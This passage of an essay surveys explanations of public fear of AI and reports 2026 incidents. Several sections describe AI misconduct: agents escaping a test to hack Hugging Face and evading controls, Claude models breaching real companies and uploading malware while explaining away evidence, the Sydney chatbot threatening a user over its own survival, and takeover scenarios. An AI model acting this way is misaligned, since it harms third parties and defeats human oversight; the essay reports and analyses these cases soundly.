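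That is slightly unfair, because his 2015 essay does consider a machine so good at one goal, such as commandeering energy, that it overrides human safety. He replied that engineers would build in safeguards, as they do with table saws, and that progress was slow enough for people to correct mistakes at every stage. AI has since advanced much faster than he expected, and it has not needed an alpha male's psychology to do harm. In July 2026, agents developed by OpenAI hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to examine datasets there.

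In a later answer to the paperclip example, reprinted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, Pinker says that a system pursuing one goal while oblivious to all others would be "artificially stupid". But a machine could know that people object to becoming paperclips and still not care, as Dung argues about morality. Pinker also doubts that an advanced society would give such a system power. This is a better point, but it assumes that people could recognise the system in time.

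In an essay for the book *Possible Minds*, Pinker grouped the fear of AI with earlier scares, including Faust, the Sorcerer's Apprentice, HAL and the Y2K bug. Two of these are poor examples of needless worry about a domineering machine, because the apprentice's broom doesn't seek power and programmers spent years repairing the Y2K bug before 2000.

### Conquerors

In *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020), the Cambridge philosopher Stephen Cave traces the fear to the political idea that those who reason better should rule. Aristotle used this idea to justify the rule of masters over slaves, men over women and humans over animals. For most of the next two thousand years, Europeans cared more about piety and noble birth. The idea returned in the seventeenth century, when republicans wanted talent to replace inheritance and colonial powers wanted an excuse for taking other people's land.

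Later, scientists tried to support the ranking with skull measurements and then with test scores. American psychologists tested 1.75 million army recruits during the First World War. Carl Brigham used the results to rank what he considered races, with the "Nordic" group at the top. He eventually admitted that his analysis of inherited racial differences was baseless, but by then it had contributed to much stricter immigration laws. Cave wrote in an earlier essay, *Intelligence*, that calling people intelligent or unintelligent has always been a judgement on what they may do.

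Cave argues that a culture with this history will naturally expect more intelligent machines to enslave it, and he cites *The War of the Worlds* as the same idea with aliens. He also uses this argument to explain the researcher Kate Crawford's observation that affluent white men were the loudest voices on superintelligence. In his account, such men have long justified their privileges by claiming superior intelligence, so they have the most to lose to a more intelligent machine. Other people might worry less, because people who call themselves superior already oppress them. Cave offers this explanation as a possibility and cites no survey. A simpler explanation is that affluent white men were the loudest voices on most subjects in technology.

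The history is well documented, but it also gives people a reason to be afraid. Cave notes that European technology was both a means of conquest and part of its justification. The conquest happened even though the justification was false. A machine could likewise have the means to conquer people without ever claiming a right to rule them. The fear also isn't limited to former conquerors. Liu Cixin comes from China, which foreign powers repeatedly invaded, and his dark-forest hunters shoot without ranking anybody's intelligence.

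Cave and his colleague Kanta Dihal added race to this account in *The Whiteness of AI*, also published in 2020. They argue that people mostly imagine and portray intelligent machines as White. In a University of Cambridge announcement, Dihal said this was to be expected of a society that had associated intelligence with White Europeans for centuries. Science Focus' *Racial inequality exacerbated by 'white AI'* reports that the pair contrasted these machines with film aliens, which often draw on other racial stereotypes, from the "orientalised" Ming the Merciless to Jar Jar Binks, a Caribbean caricature.

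Quillette's *The White of the AI* (2021) objected that the essence of AI is the automation of mathematics and logic. That may be true of the software, but Cave and Dihal's claim is about how people picture it. If they are right, White people who fear AI are imagining someone rather like themselves in charge. This fits the idea that conquerors expect to be conquered, but it is hard to reconcile with other critics' charge that people fear AI because it is different.

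*Super-Frankenstein and the Masculine Imaginary* argues that straight white men fear that AI will subordinate them as they have subordinated others. Boghossian, Lindsay and Pluckrose wrote it as a hoax, under a fictitious scholar's name, as part of a project to embarrass academic journals. The hoax shows how little evidence someone needs to reach a conclusion similar to Cave's, but it doesn't refute Cave, who has historical evidence.

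### Companies and markets

The American science-fiction writer Ted Chiang began a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, "Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear", with an example from Elon Musk, in which an AI assigned to pick strawberries ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang thought technologists found this plausible because they already knew companies that pursued growth single-mindedly and ignored the damage. He said that both the machine and the company lack insight, the ability to consider whether what they are doing is a good idea. The people who run companies have that ability, but in his view capitalism doesn't reward them for using it.

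Current Affairs' *The Singularity Prophets* (2020) similarly argued that people who worry about a sudden explosion of machine intelligence overlook businesses that already use AI to spy on and manipulate people.

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi widened the comparison in a 2023 article for *The Economist*. They wrote that people have lived for centuries with huge, impersonal systems that nobody fully understands, above all markets and bureaucracies, and likened these to Lovecraft's shoggoths. Markets reduce what millions of people know to prices, and bureaucracies reduce people's lives to categories on a form. These systems can do people great harm without malice, but they also make modern life possible. Farrell and Shalizi saw language models, the systems behind chatbots, as another way of condensing human knowledge. They thought it more useful to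 study how the models would affect markets and bureaucracies than to wait for a new kind of monster.

If the heedless maximiser is really a description of the corporation, the people who fear it have noticed a real danger. A company can poison a river to save money even when all its staff have consciences. That makes the paperclip machine more believable, since it would have no staff with consciences. The comparison is more reassuring about control, because governments have forced companies to stop employing small children, and employees can resign or talk to reporters. But an AI system that did its own work would not depend on employees who might refuse.

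### Monsters and panics

In 1996 the literary scholar Jeffrey Jerome Cohen proposed seven theses about monsters, starting with the claim that they embody the fears and desires of the culture that produces them. Tlili (2025) applies the theses to AI in *Between Fear and Desire, the "Monster" Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. In Tlili's version of one thesis, fear of the monster is really fear of the self, whereas Cohen wrote that it is really a kind of desire. Tlili's examples include people who feel incompetent because they can't use AI, and the discomfort of seeing a system repeat human prejudices.

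The idea of projection describes some worries about present tools well, but it can't show whether a monster is imaginary. Stories about wolves reveal a lot about the people who told them, but wolves were also a real threat to those people's sheep. The idea also doesn't account for the prejudiced system, which resembles people because developers trained it on records of human behaviour.

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, prefer the sociologist Stanley Cohen's idea of a moral panic. In a typical moral panic, the press exaggerates a minor incident, public figures condemn a marginal group as a threat to society, and the authorities introduce measures that outlast the alarm. Luccioni and LaCroix call the panic about AI inverted because its main promoters lead or invest in the companies that build AI, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

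They argue that warnings about a product destroying civilisation also advertise its power, and that expensive licensing rules would keep out smaller competitors. Meanwhile, people pay less attention to the industry's use of energy, water and labour. They object to accounts of the Hugging Face incident that blamed "rogue" agents for what they regard as OpenAI's security failures. Rehak (2025) similarly argues in *AI Narrative Breakdown* that AI systems have no intentions of their own, and that calling them agents diverts attention from the organisations that make and use them.

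Companies may well profit from the alarm, but as with the newspapers in 1938, a motive to exaggerate doesn't prove that they did. Wiener and Good gave their warnings decades before anyone had such a product to sell. People who play down the danger can have interests too. New Humanist points out that Peter Thiel, who warned early against overregulating AI out of fear, has invested in a range of AI companies. People who call the fear a "moral panic" assume what they need to show, since the term means alarm far greater than the actual harm.

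Rehak is right that companies should answer for what their systems do. But a system can do harm without intentions of its own, as Wiener's bottle factory does, and holding its owner responsible afterwards doesn't prevent the harm.

*We're not about to awaken an evil digital god*, a 2026 opinion piece in Live Science, describes the fear of an evil AI as a projection. It says that people look at AI as if into a mirror, imagine a consciousness behind the glass and fill it with their own nightmares. But it also warns about systems of limited intelligence that pursue narrow objectives and have access to critical infrastructure, and it uses the paperclip machine to explain the danger.

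The history of projection is a good reason to sort the premises this way. The ideas that a superior machine would despise us and that every mind has a place on a single scale come mostly from habit. A system can be far better than people at one task and worse at another, so even if we know it is "more intelligent", we still know little about whether it could take control. There is much better evidence that a capable agent with a narrow aim may harm others, because people, companies and now some AI agents have done so. That evidence doesn't settle whether an AI system could do this on a scale that threatened everyone, and neither can a study of the people who worry about it.

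### Carlsmith on distrust

In 2024 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, a series of ten essays. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.) Carlsmith thinks AI might kill everyone, but he also asks what distrust does to the people who feel it. He warns readers not to mistake a philosophical mood for a prediction, because what matters most is what AI systems will actually do.

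The series is mainly about an outlook Carlsmith calls "deep atheism" and finds most clearly in Yudkowsky. In a lecture on the essays, he explained that it combines two beliefs. The first is that no underlying goodness guides nature. The second, which is close to the orthogonality thesis, is that a chess program will never decide it ought to help the meek, however much it improves. Someone who holds both beliefs can't rely on nature or on other minds to produce a good future, and will be tempted to take control.

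Carlsmith points out an awkward resemblance between the imagined AI and the people who fear it. They condemn the AI for wanting to use the whole universe for its own purposes, but Yudkowsky says that he wants to "eat the galaxies" too, in order to fill them with beings who can wonder at the world. The blogger Scott Alexander fears that competition, in markets as well as in evolution, favours whoever gives up goodness for power. He proposes putting a "Gardener" in charge of the universe, though he admits that central control risks producing a Stalin.

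This charge of projection has the most direct evidence of any, because Carlsmith draws on what these writers say about themselves. But he doesn't think it makes people equivalent to paperclip machines, since good people put ethical limits on how they pursue power. He also concedes a point that Pinker could reasonably welcome, that one of the weaker parts of the case for AI risk is the claim that almost all capable agents will seek power in dangerous ways. An agent has less reason to seize resources if its goal has a deadline or if it gains little from having more of them.

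The distrust also tends to spread from AIs to people. Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, so that a powerful AI with slightly wrong values could produce a nearly worthless future. Carlsmith asks why the same would not apply to slight differences between people. One of Yudkowsky's examples of a ruined future is a world where everyone enjoys perfect experiences inside a simulation, but some of Carlsmith's friends would find such a world entirely acceptable. Taken to its conclusion, the argument implies that each of us should trust nobody else with great power, or even our own future selves, who might change their minds after reading a book. Yudkowsky doesn't go that far, and Carlsmith thinks the conclusion is a reason to re-examine the premises.

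The economist Robin Hanson more bluntly accuses people who fear AI of "othering" it, or treating difference itself as a threat. He expects AI systems to think roughly as humans do because they will have to fit into human jobs, and he expects them to obey the law for the same reasons people do. He also expects our descendants' values to drift far from ours even without AI, so he regards a special fear of machines as mere favouritism towards our own kind.

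In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Carlsmith replies that some differences justify fear, such as a neighbour's willingness to murder. He doubts that training AIs for human jobs would give them human values, or that laws would keep protecting people if AIs held most of the power. He finds the point about descendants harder to dismiss. If our descendants' values would horrify us, the argument for controlling AI seems to justify controlling our descendants too, which makes him uneasy.

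A reader defended Hanson on another point, arguing that clever people don't unite against everyone else because they don't think of themselves as one side, and that AI systems might not either. A machine that plotted against humans would also risk exposure every time it tried to recruit another. A second reader answered that if AI systems weren't reliably well behaved, the result might look much the same to us. There is some historical support for the second reader's view, since the European empires fought one another for centuries while conquering other peoples.

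Carlsmith wants people to approach unfamiliar minds more gently, but he knows that gentleness can be fatal. In the first essay, he recalls a documentary about a diver who slowly befriends a wild octopus, and another about Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska. Treadwell loved the bears and refused to put electric fences around his camp. In 2003 one of them killed and ate him and his girlfriend. Carlsmith thinks Treadwell was right to see the bears as fellow creatures, though they didn't return the feeling. He also dislikes words such as "optimizer" because they suggest being killed by a mindless industrial process, when a dangerous AI might be conscious. It can still be right to fight a conscious AI, just as it can be right to fight enemy soldiers who have anxious mothers.

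The fear itself can also do damage. *New Humanist* warns that it could lead democracies to suspend freedoms for an emergency that never comes. A reader's summary, *1-page outline of Carlsmith’s otherness and control series*, says that people who overestimate the chance of conflict may make it slightly more likely, as Liu's hunters do.

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith looks for a way to oppose the paperclip machine, which he calls Clippy, without behaving like it. He imagines a group of kind, law-abiding people who spend all their money on paperclips and keep neat stacks in their gardens. A liberal society would leave them alone, as it does stamp collectors. He therefore separates the fear that AI systems will kill or rob people, which can justify self-defence, from the fear that they will use what is properly theirs for something we find pointless. The second fear alone gives us much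 less right to interfere.

Carlsmith admits that it is often hard to say what properly belongs to whom. His example also leaves out power. Neighbours can safely tolerate the paperclip collectors because they can call the police if the stacks spread into other people's gardens. People might have to decide whether to tolerate a superintelligence without knowing whether anyone could stop it.

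## 2022 to 2026: chatbots described as alien minds, and public alarm

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, giving anyone with an internet connection access to a chatbot that answered in fluent, polite English. Within months, well-known people were calling such systems alien minds, although ChatGPT had learned from an enormous quantity of human writing and so ought to have been the least alien machine yet built.

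### The shoggoth

On 30 December 2022 a Twitter user called Tetraspace posted a drawing of two shoggoths, the shapeless slaves who rebel in Lovecraft's *At the Mountains of Madness*. Both are heaps of eyes and tentacles. The first is labelled "GPT-3", the name of an OpenAI language model. The second, labelled "GPT-3 + RLHF", is the same monster with a small smiley-face mask.

The labels refer to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model gets part of a passage from a very large body of text and guesses what comes next. After each guess, the training program slightly adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to improve the next one. The resulting model can continue almost any text, including a recipe, a sermon or a death threat. In the second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's answers, and developers train it to give the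 kind people prefer. This stage is much shorter, and the drawing suggests that it only covers up whatever the first stage produced.

Tetraspace later told Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, that the monster stood for something that thinks in a way people don't understand. Tetraspace added that Lovecraft's most powerful beings are dangerous because they are indifferent to humans, not because they dislike them. The first claim is largely true of language models, because engineers write the training program but nobody writes the numbers it produces, and researchers can explain only parts of what those numbers do. The second is a prediction that a powerful AI would have different goals from ours. It doesn't follow from the first, because a mind can be hard to understand without being indifferent to people.

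Lovecraft's shoggoths have no language of their own and speak only by imitating the voices of the Old Ones who made them. This strengthens the comparison with chatbots, though people who make the comparison rarely mention it.

### Sydney

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot built on a newer OpenAI model to its search engine, Bing. Users soon found that it sometimes called itself Sydney, a name Microsoft had used internally, and that it could become hostile. It repeatedly told one user that the year was still 2022 and demanded an apology when the user contradicted it. After Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, published the chatbot's confidential instructions, it called him a threat and wrote that it would probably choose its own survival over his.

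Roose talked to Sydney for about two hours. He asked about its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of their personality that people hide. The chatbot wrote that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be alive. Then it said it loved him and kept telling him that his marriage was unhappy. An AI researcher later congratulated him on glimpsing the shoggoth.

If Sydney's messages showed what was behind the mask, it was surprisingly human. Unlike Wells's Martians, Sydney was jealous, needy and melodramatic, and it begged Roose, a journalist, to leave his wife. It was closer to HAL as Kubrick described it, a machine with too much feeling, or at least wrote as if it were. Roose had also invited it to describe a dark side, and a system that learned by continuing texts might well continue the conversation as a story would. Researchers have since tested whether fiction in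 the training text affects how models behave. Microsoft said that very long conversations could confuse the chatbot, and limited users to five questions at a time.

People have seen minds in much simpler programs than Sydney, a tendency that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter named the "ELIZA effect". Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, recall ELIZA itself, a 1960s chatbot that impressed its users by imitating a therapist with a few simple rules. The effect probably explains some of the alarm about Sydney, but what Sydney wrote still mattered, because a company had released a chatbot to the public without knowing that it would threaten its users.

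### "Alien intelligence"

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, suggested in his book *The Inevitable* (2016) that AI could just as well stand for "alien intelligence". He meant this as praise, because he thought minds that worked differently from ours would solve problems we couldn't. The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari used the phrase as a warning in *The Economist* in April 2023, writing that humanity had just met an alien intelligence on Earth and knew little about it except that it might destroy our civilisation. A few days later, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the kind of AI behind chatbots, told *MIT Technology Review* that he sometimes felt as if aliens had landed and nobody had noticed because they spoke such good English.

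Harari explained in *Nexus* (2024) that by "alien" he meant how AI makes decisions, not where it comes from. One of his examples is a move that Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Commentators took the move for a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win the game. The example is better evidence that AI can be alien than that chatbots are, because AlphaGo improved mainly by playing against itself and so could find moves that no human would consider, while a chatbot learns in pretraining to predict what a human would write next.

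Yudkowsky made the strongest use of the comparison in *Time* in March 2023. He asked readers to imagine a whole alien civilisation that thinks millions of times faster than people do, rather than a bookish thinker sending hostile emails. The image resembles Vinge's prisoner with slow-witted masters, but with a civilisation in place of the single prisoner.

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the institute Yudkowsky had co-founded, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. They describe modern AI systems as grown rather than crafted, because training selects whatever arrangement of numbers produces good results. The makers can't tell from those numbers what the system will want once it is far more capable and has other options.

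Yudkowsky and Soares mainly compare AI training to evolution, which shaped people to eat energy-rich food by making sweetness pleasant. People then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but doesn't provide the energy. An observer who knew only what evolution had "trained" our ancestors to do would hardly have predicted this. They think a superintelligence trained to be helpful would similarly end up wanting something strange, that helping people would be a poor way to get it, and that we would die as a side effect. They tell a story about an AI called Sable to show how this could happen, but say the details of any such story are bound to be wrong.

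The explanation is still different goals, as it was for the paperclip machine, but nobody has to give the machine a foolish goal. This answers one of the weaker points in Bostrom's argument. The comparison with evolution also has a weakness, because nobody was there to inspect evolution's results or explain its goal. Developers can test a model, find that it has learned the wrong thing and train it again. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that tests on a weak system reveal little about a strong one, and that developers may not get a second attempt with a strong one.

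### Built from human language

The most obvious objection to describing chatbots as alien minds is that language models learn from people. In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan and two colleagues proposed that we think of a chatbot as playing characters. Pretraining gives it a huge stock of them, because human writing is full of people with recognisable motives, and later training encourages it to stick to one helpful character. On this view, Sydney was a badly chosen character, and the model playing it may have had no plans of its own, only the ability to play other characters.

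Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an actor who learns to imitate drunks does not become drunk. Likewise, a system that predicts people's words need not resemble those people. That is right, but it also weakens their case, because a model that writes like a villain need not be one. Both sides could be right, since the process that produces the text may be quite unlike human thinking while the conduct it produces, which is what affects people, follows human patterns.

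The fact that chatbots follow human patterns is only partly reassuring. Shanahan and his colleagues pointed out that once a chatbot can send messages and use other software, it could do as much harm by playing someone who wants to survive as a person who really wants to. The human writing that chatbots learn from also includes accounts of the conquest of Tasmania and the arguments people made for it.

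Developers now try to choose the character. In 2022 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described how it trained a model to criticise and revise its own answers according to a written list of principles. In January 2026 it published a much longer document, a constitution addressed to Claude, in which it gives reasons for the values it wants Claude to have. Anthropic also tells Claude there that the record of human civilisation shaped it deeply, and that it need not feel like an outsider to that civilisation. OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec. These texts resemble a moral education more than Asimov's three laws, and they are an attempt to make a mind that does have moral constraints. In the summer of 2026 the public learned that such attempts could fall far short.

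### Tests that reached real companies

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had got out of a controlled test and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched its own records and eventually reported four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests (Anthropic, 2026). The models had to break into a fictional target and find hidden information. They were told that they had no internet access, but a setup error had given it to them. They were also not told which systems were off limits.

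In July, Anthropic more or less blamed faulty instructions, suggesting that the models had attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of the simulation. By September it had changed its mind, admitting that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. Its new assessment found two faults in the models themselves: biased reasoning, a tendency to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish the task.

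The worst case involved the model Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded malicious software to a public library that programmers use. Fifteen systems installed it. The reasoning the model wrote before acting repeatedly described everything as simulated. Anthropic's researchers reran the model from various points in the task, with the evidence altered to look more real. It acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Separate copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the task's history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

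The other models did somewhat better. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was allowed to attack because the company shared a name with the fictional target. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real, but in Anthropic's reruns it usually kept going.

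Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in these four cases and no attempt to hide what the models had done, so there is no sign here of Skynet or the treacherous turn. Wiener's bottle factory is a closer match, though unlike the models, it had no evidence to ignore. The models' behavior also resembles a familiar human failing, that of a worker who badly wants to finish a job and talks himself into believing that the rules don't apply.

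The finding has limits. Anthropic was investigating its own product, although it has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, access to the records and to staff. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answer, which fits poorly with a clean record on concealment. The four cases also leave out a fifth, mentioned in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, saw Mythos 5 take unauthorised actions on the internet during a test. The testers had meant it to have internet access, so a wrongly configured test can't explain those actions.

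Newer Claude models behave better but still take harmful actions in tests. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two later models did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic could not find a single cause in its training.

Some people doubted that the disclosures were a confession. In Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, the analyst Chirag Mehta jokingly paraphrased the company as boasting, "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3." But a firm that only wanted to advertise seems unlikely to publish a transcript of its model doing harm and say that its pre-release tests had missed the problem.

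### Explained with films

Reporters had to explain these incidents to people who had never heard of Hugging Face, and many used films to do it. *Cineplexity*, a segment on the American public radio network NPR, opened with Kyle Reese's line from *The Terminator* about a machine that decided humanity's fate in a microsecond, followed by Agent Smith calling human beings a disease in *The Matrix*. The host Scott Detrow said that if you give AI too much power, it will seize control and come to kill you, and that James Cameron had laid this out very clearly.

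His colleague Geoff Brumfiel, a science correspondent, preferred *2001* and *Ex Machina* (2014). In *Ex Machina*, a robot called Ava wins the trust of a young programmer, uses it to escape and leaves him locked inside the building. By the end, it is clear that he never knew what she was thinking. Brumfiel compared this with Hugging Face, where by his account 1,200 agents had coordinated an attack. He said nobody had told them to do it, but this was how they went about the task they had.

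Brumfiel's choice fits the incidents better, because his point was that makers can lose track of what they have made even when they mean well. Detrow's films are about machines that have turned against humanity, and nobody has reported that happening. Even *Ex Machina* overstates the Anthropic cases, since Ava deceives someone on purpose. OpenAI's case may be closer to the film. A column in The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, quotes the company as saying that its agents had worked around controls, collaborated through unapproved channels and taken "dangerous actions that no human directed".

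Neither broadcaster took the films as forecasts. Detrow didn't think AI was anywhere close to seizing nuclear silos, and Brumfiel wasn't sure that we were heading for a future like *The Terminator*. Brumfiel also complained that it makes no thermodynamic sense for the machines in *The Matrix* to use people as batteries.

The *Free Press Journal* column was less careful. It began by remarking that science fiction tends to come true, and it listed Asimov among the writers who had foreseen the danger, although he had thought most such fears silly. People can easily make this mistake after something frightening has happened, because they remember all science fiction as a warning.

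Anthis and colleagues suggest one explanation for why people make such comparisons. They analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024 and interviewed 57 people who work in AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They found people struggling to keep up with the news, discuss it with friends and colleagues outside their field, decide who is responsible for AI's effects, and weigh competing priorities. People cope by using frames, which are ready-made ways of interpreting events. A well-known film is a convenient frame, particularly in a four-minute radio conversation.

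The same study identifies three debates in which these frames compete: whether engineers design AI from the top down or its abilities emerge from below, whether it is a tool or something more like a mind, and whether to slow its development or speed it up. The shoggoth drawing reflects the view that AI's abilities emerge from below and that it is more like a mind. The debate over speed dominated the autumn of 2026. The study's data end before the test incidents, and its interviews were with professionals, so it can't show how the wider public made sense of those incidents.

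### What Americans say they fear

In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), Minnesota truck driver Ron Theusch brings up *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and says people relate to it. But his main worry about AI is that self-driving trucks will take his job. Opinion polls suggest he is fairly typical.

He was commenting on an AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research poll of 2,140 American adults, conducted from 24 to 28 September 2026. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64 percent said AI was developing too fast and only 8 percent said too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

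Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 percent already held that view in February, five months before OpenAI's disclosure. The two polls aren't strictly comparable, because Pew let people say they weren't sure, and 16 percent did. Still, the summer's break-ins and warnings don't seem to have changed many minds about the pace of AI.

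The share of people who fear that AI will wipe out humanity depends heavily on how the question is worded. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". (Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity* gives the sample as 1,202 people, interviewed on 24 to 27 September.) That wording sets a low bar because it includes even remote possibilities. An October poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post* asked about the level of risk instead. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction. Far more saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73 percent) or eliminating many jobs (65 percent).

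Earlier in the year, Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, described a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted from 29 May to 3 June. It found that 27 percent thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues. The title's "don't care" is too strong, because a person can dread extinction and still rank the cost of living above it, especially when nobody has offered a way to vote against it. But the survey does suggest that many people hold this belief without it much affecting their other political views.

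People are also more afraid of humans using AI to do harm than of AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked which was the greater concern, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on interviews with 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, found that most worried AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that a larger majority worried people would use the models to harm others.

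Fear for jobs has grown. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of 3,488 adults on 22 to 28 June, 71 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in August 2024. Recent polls include fewer questions about misinformation. Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI Than Excited* reports that 77 percent of more than 4,400 adults in an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll worried about political chaos, for instance from faked videos, while fewer worried about permanent job losses. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that AI "harming the political process" ranked third this spring in Chapman University's survey of American fears, behind corrupt officials and another world war.

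The polls mostly agree on what to do about AI. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, in which 55 percent thought slowing AI development would be good and 13 percent thought it would be bad. CBS News found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely. Quinnipiac found that 30 percent would stop developing powerful systems, but its question added "until their safety can be evaluated", which makes a halt sound much more reasonable.

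Pew's longest-running question gives some idea of when the mood changed. The share of adults who said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023, and was 52 percent again in June 2026. The rise coincided with the spread of ChatGPT, the news coverage of Sydney, and the warnings from Hinton and Harari, but the poll can't be used to separate the effects of these events from one another or from the effect of people's own experience with chatbots. Researchers have run experiments to try to isolate the effect of stories.

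The most worried people are young, which is weak evidence against old films being a major cause of the alarm. Gallup (2026) found that 47 percent of adults under 30 now think AI does more harm than good, up from 36 percent in 2025, and few of them can have seen *Terminator 2* in a cinema. Their worry is surprising because they have taken up AI readily, and the Chapman survey found that people who use AI a lot worry about it less. Perhaps heavy users worry less than other people their age, while young people as a group worry more because they have more to lose if there are fewer jobs.

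In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 64 percent of Americans agreed at least somewhat that using AI in science and technology will "make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not". This worry conflicts with the picture of AI as an alien, and is closer to the fear of Siegel's pod people, who look like the neighbours they replace, than to the fear of Wells's tentacled Martians.

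## 2012 to 2026: what studies find about stories and public attitudes to AI

In framing experiments, researchers randomly assign people to different presentations of a subject and compare their opinions afterwards. Reading about AI's dangers in these experiments tends to make people somewhat more negative about AI straight away. There is much less evidence that films have frightened the public, partly because hardly anyone has run an experiment with a whole film. Some Americans mention *The Terminator* when reporters ask them about AI, but that doesn't show that the film is why they worry.

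### A robot burglar

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two whole films from 2012. In *Robot & Frank*, an ageing jewel thief with a failing memory gets a robot carer. The robot sees nothing wrong with burglary and helps him plan one, because having a project is good for his health. It is close to an amoral mind in the strict sense, though a very likeable one. The other film is about journalists who interview the inventor of a time machine and has nothing to do with robots.

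Students who had watched *Robot & Frank* had a clearer idea of what robots could do for elderly people, by a full point on a five-point scale. The difference was almost as large two weeks later. But they were only 0.16 points more willing to use such a robot themselves or get one for a relative, and with so few students the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of a third of a point to a rise of two-thirds.

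The researchers point to an indirect effect. Students with a clearer idea of care robots felt more comfortable with them, and those who felt more comfortable were more willing to use one. But only the choice of film was random, so these two links are correlations, and the comfort may have come first. The researchers also suggest that understanding a new machine better could put some people off it, which would help explain why willingness barely changed overall. They acknowledge that a film about a dangerous machine might have had a more negative effect.

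### Skynet and a sentence

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, directly tested how pictures of hostile film machines affect attitudes to AI. In March 2020 they gave a nationally representative sample of 1,936 American adults a short definition of AI. Some also read that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems. Others read that it brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity", and the rest read both sentences or neither. Most people also saw pictures of voice assistants, real household robots or two film villains. The villains were a Terminator, shown with the Skynet logo, and Ultron, the murderous robot from a 2015 *Avengers* film.

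Average support for AI, on a scale from 0 to 4, was 2.59 among people who read the hopeful sentence, 2.50 among those who read neither and 2.41 among those who read the frightening one. The difference between the hopeful and frightening groups, 0.17 standard deviations, was statistically significant, but neither group differed clearly from the people who read neither sentence. A randomly chosen reader of the hopeful sentence would support AI more than a randomly chosen reader of the frightening one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the sentences had no effect.

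The pictures made no clear difference by themselves, but they may have strengthened the text's effect. Support was lowest (2.22) among people who saw the film villains with the frightening sentence and highest (2.70) among those who saw the voice assistants with the hopeful one, as one would expect if stories make arguments more vivid. However, with 16 groups of about 120 people each, chance alone would usually produce a gap of about 0.3 points between the highest and lowest groups.

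Experiments like this also can't detect an effect that both groups already share. Most American adults already knew what a Terminator looked like, so they learned nothing new from one more picture. If 36 years of such films had made the whole country more nervous, the people who saw no picture would have been more nervous too, and comparing the two groups would not have revealed the change.

### Longer texts

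An American experiment published in 2025 used longer texts and found larger effects. In May 2024, about 3,000 adults read a definition of AI, and more than half of them also read an invented news article of about 400 words. One version promised more accurate diagnoses, safer streets and teaching suited to each child. The other covered the same subjects but warned of surveillance, students who never learn to write, and harm done by unfeeling robots.

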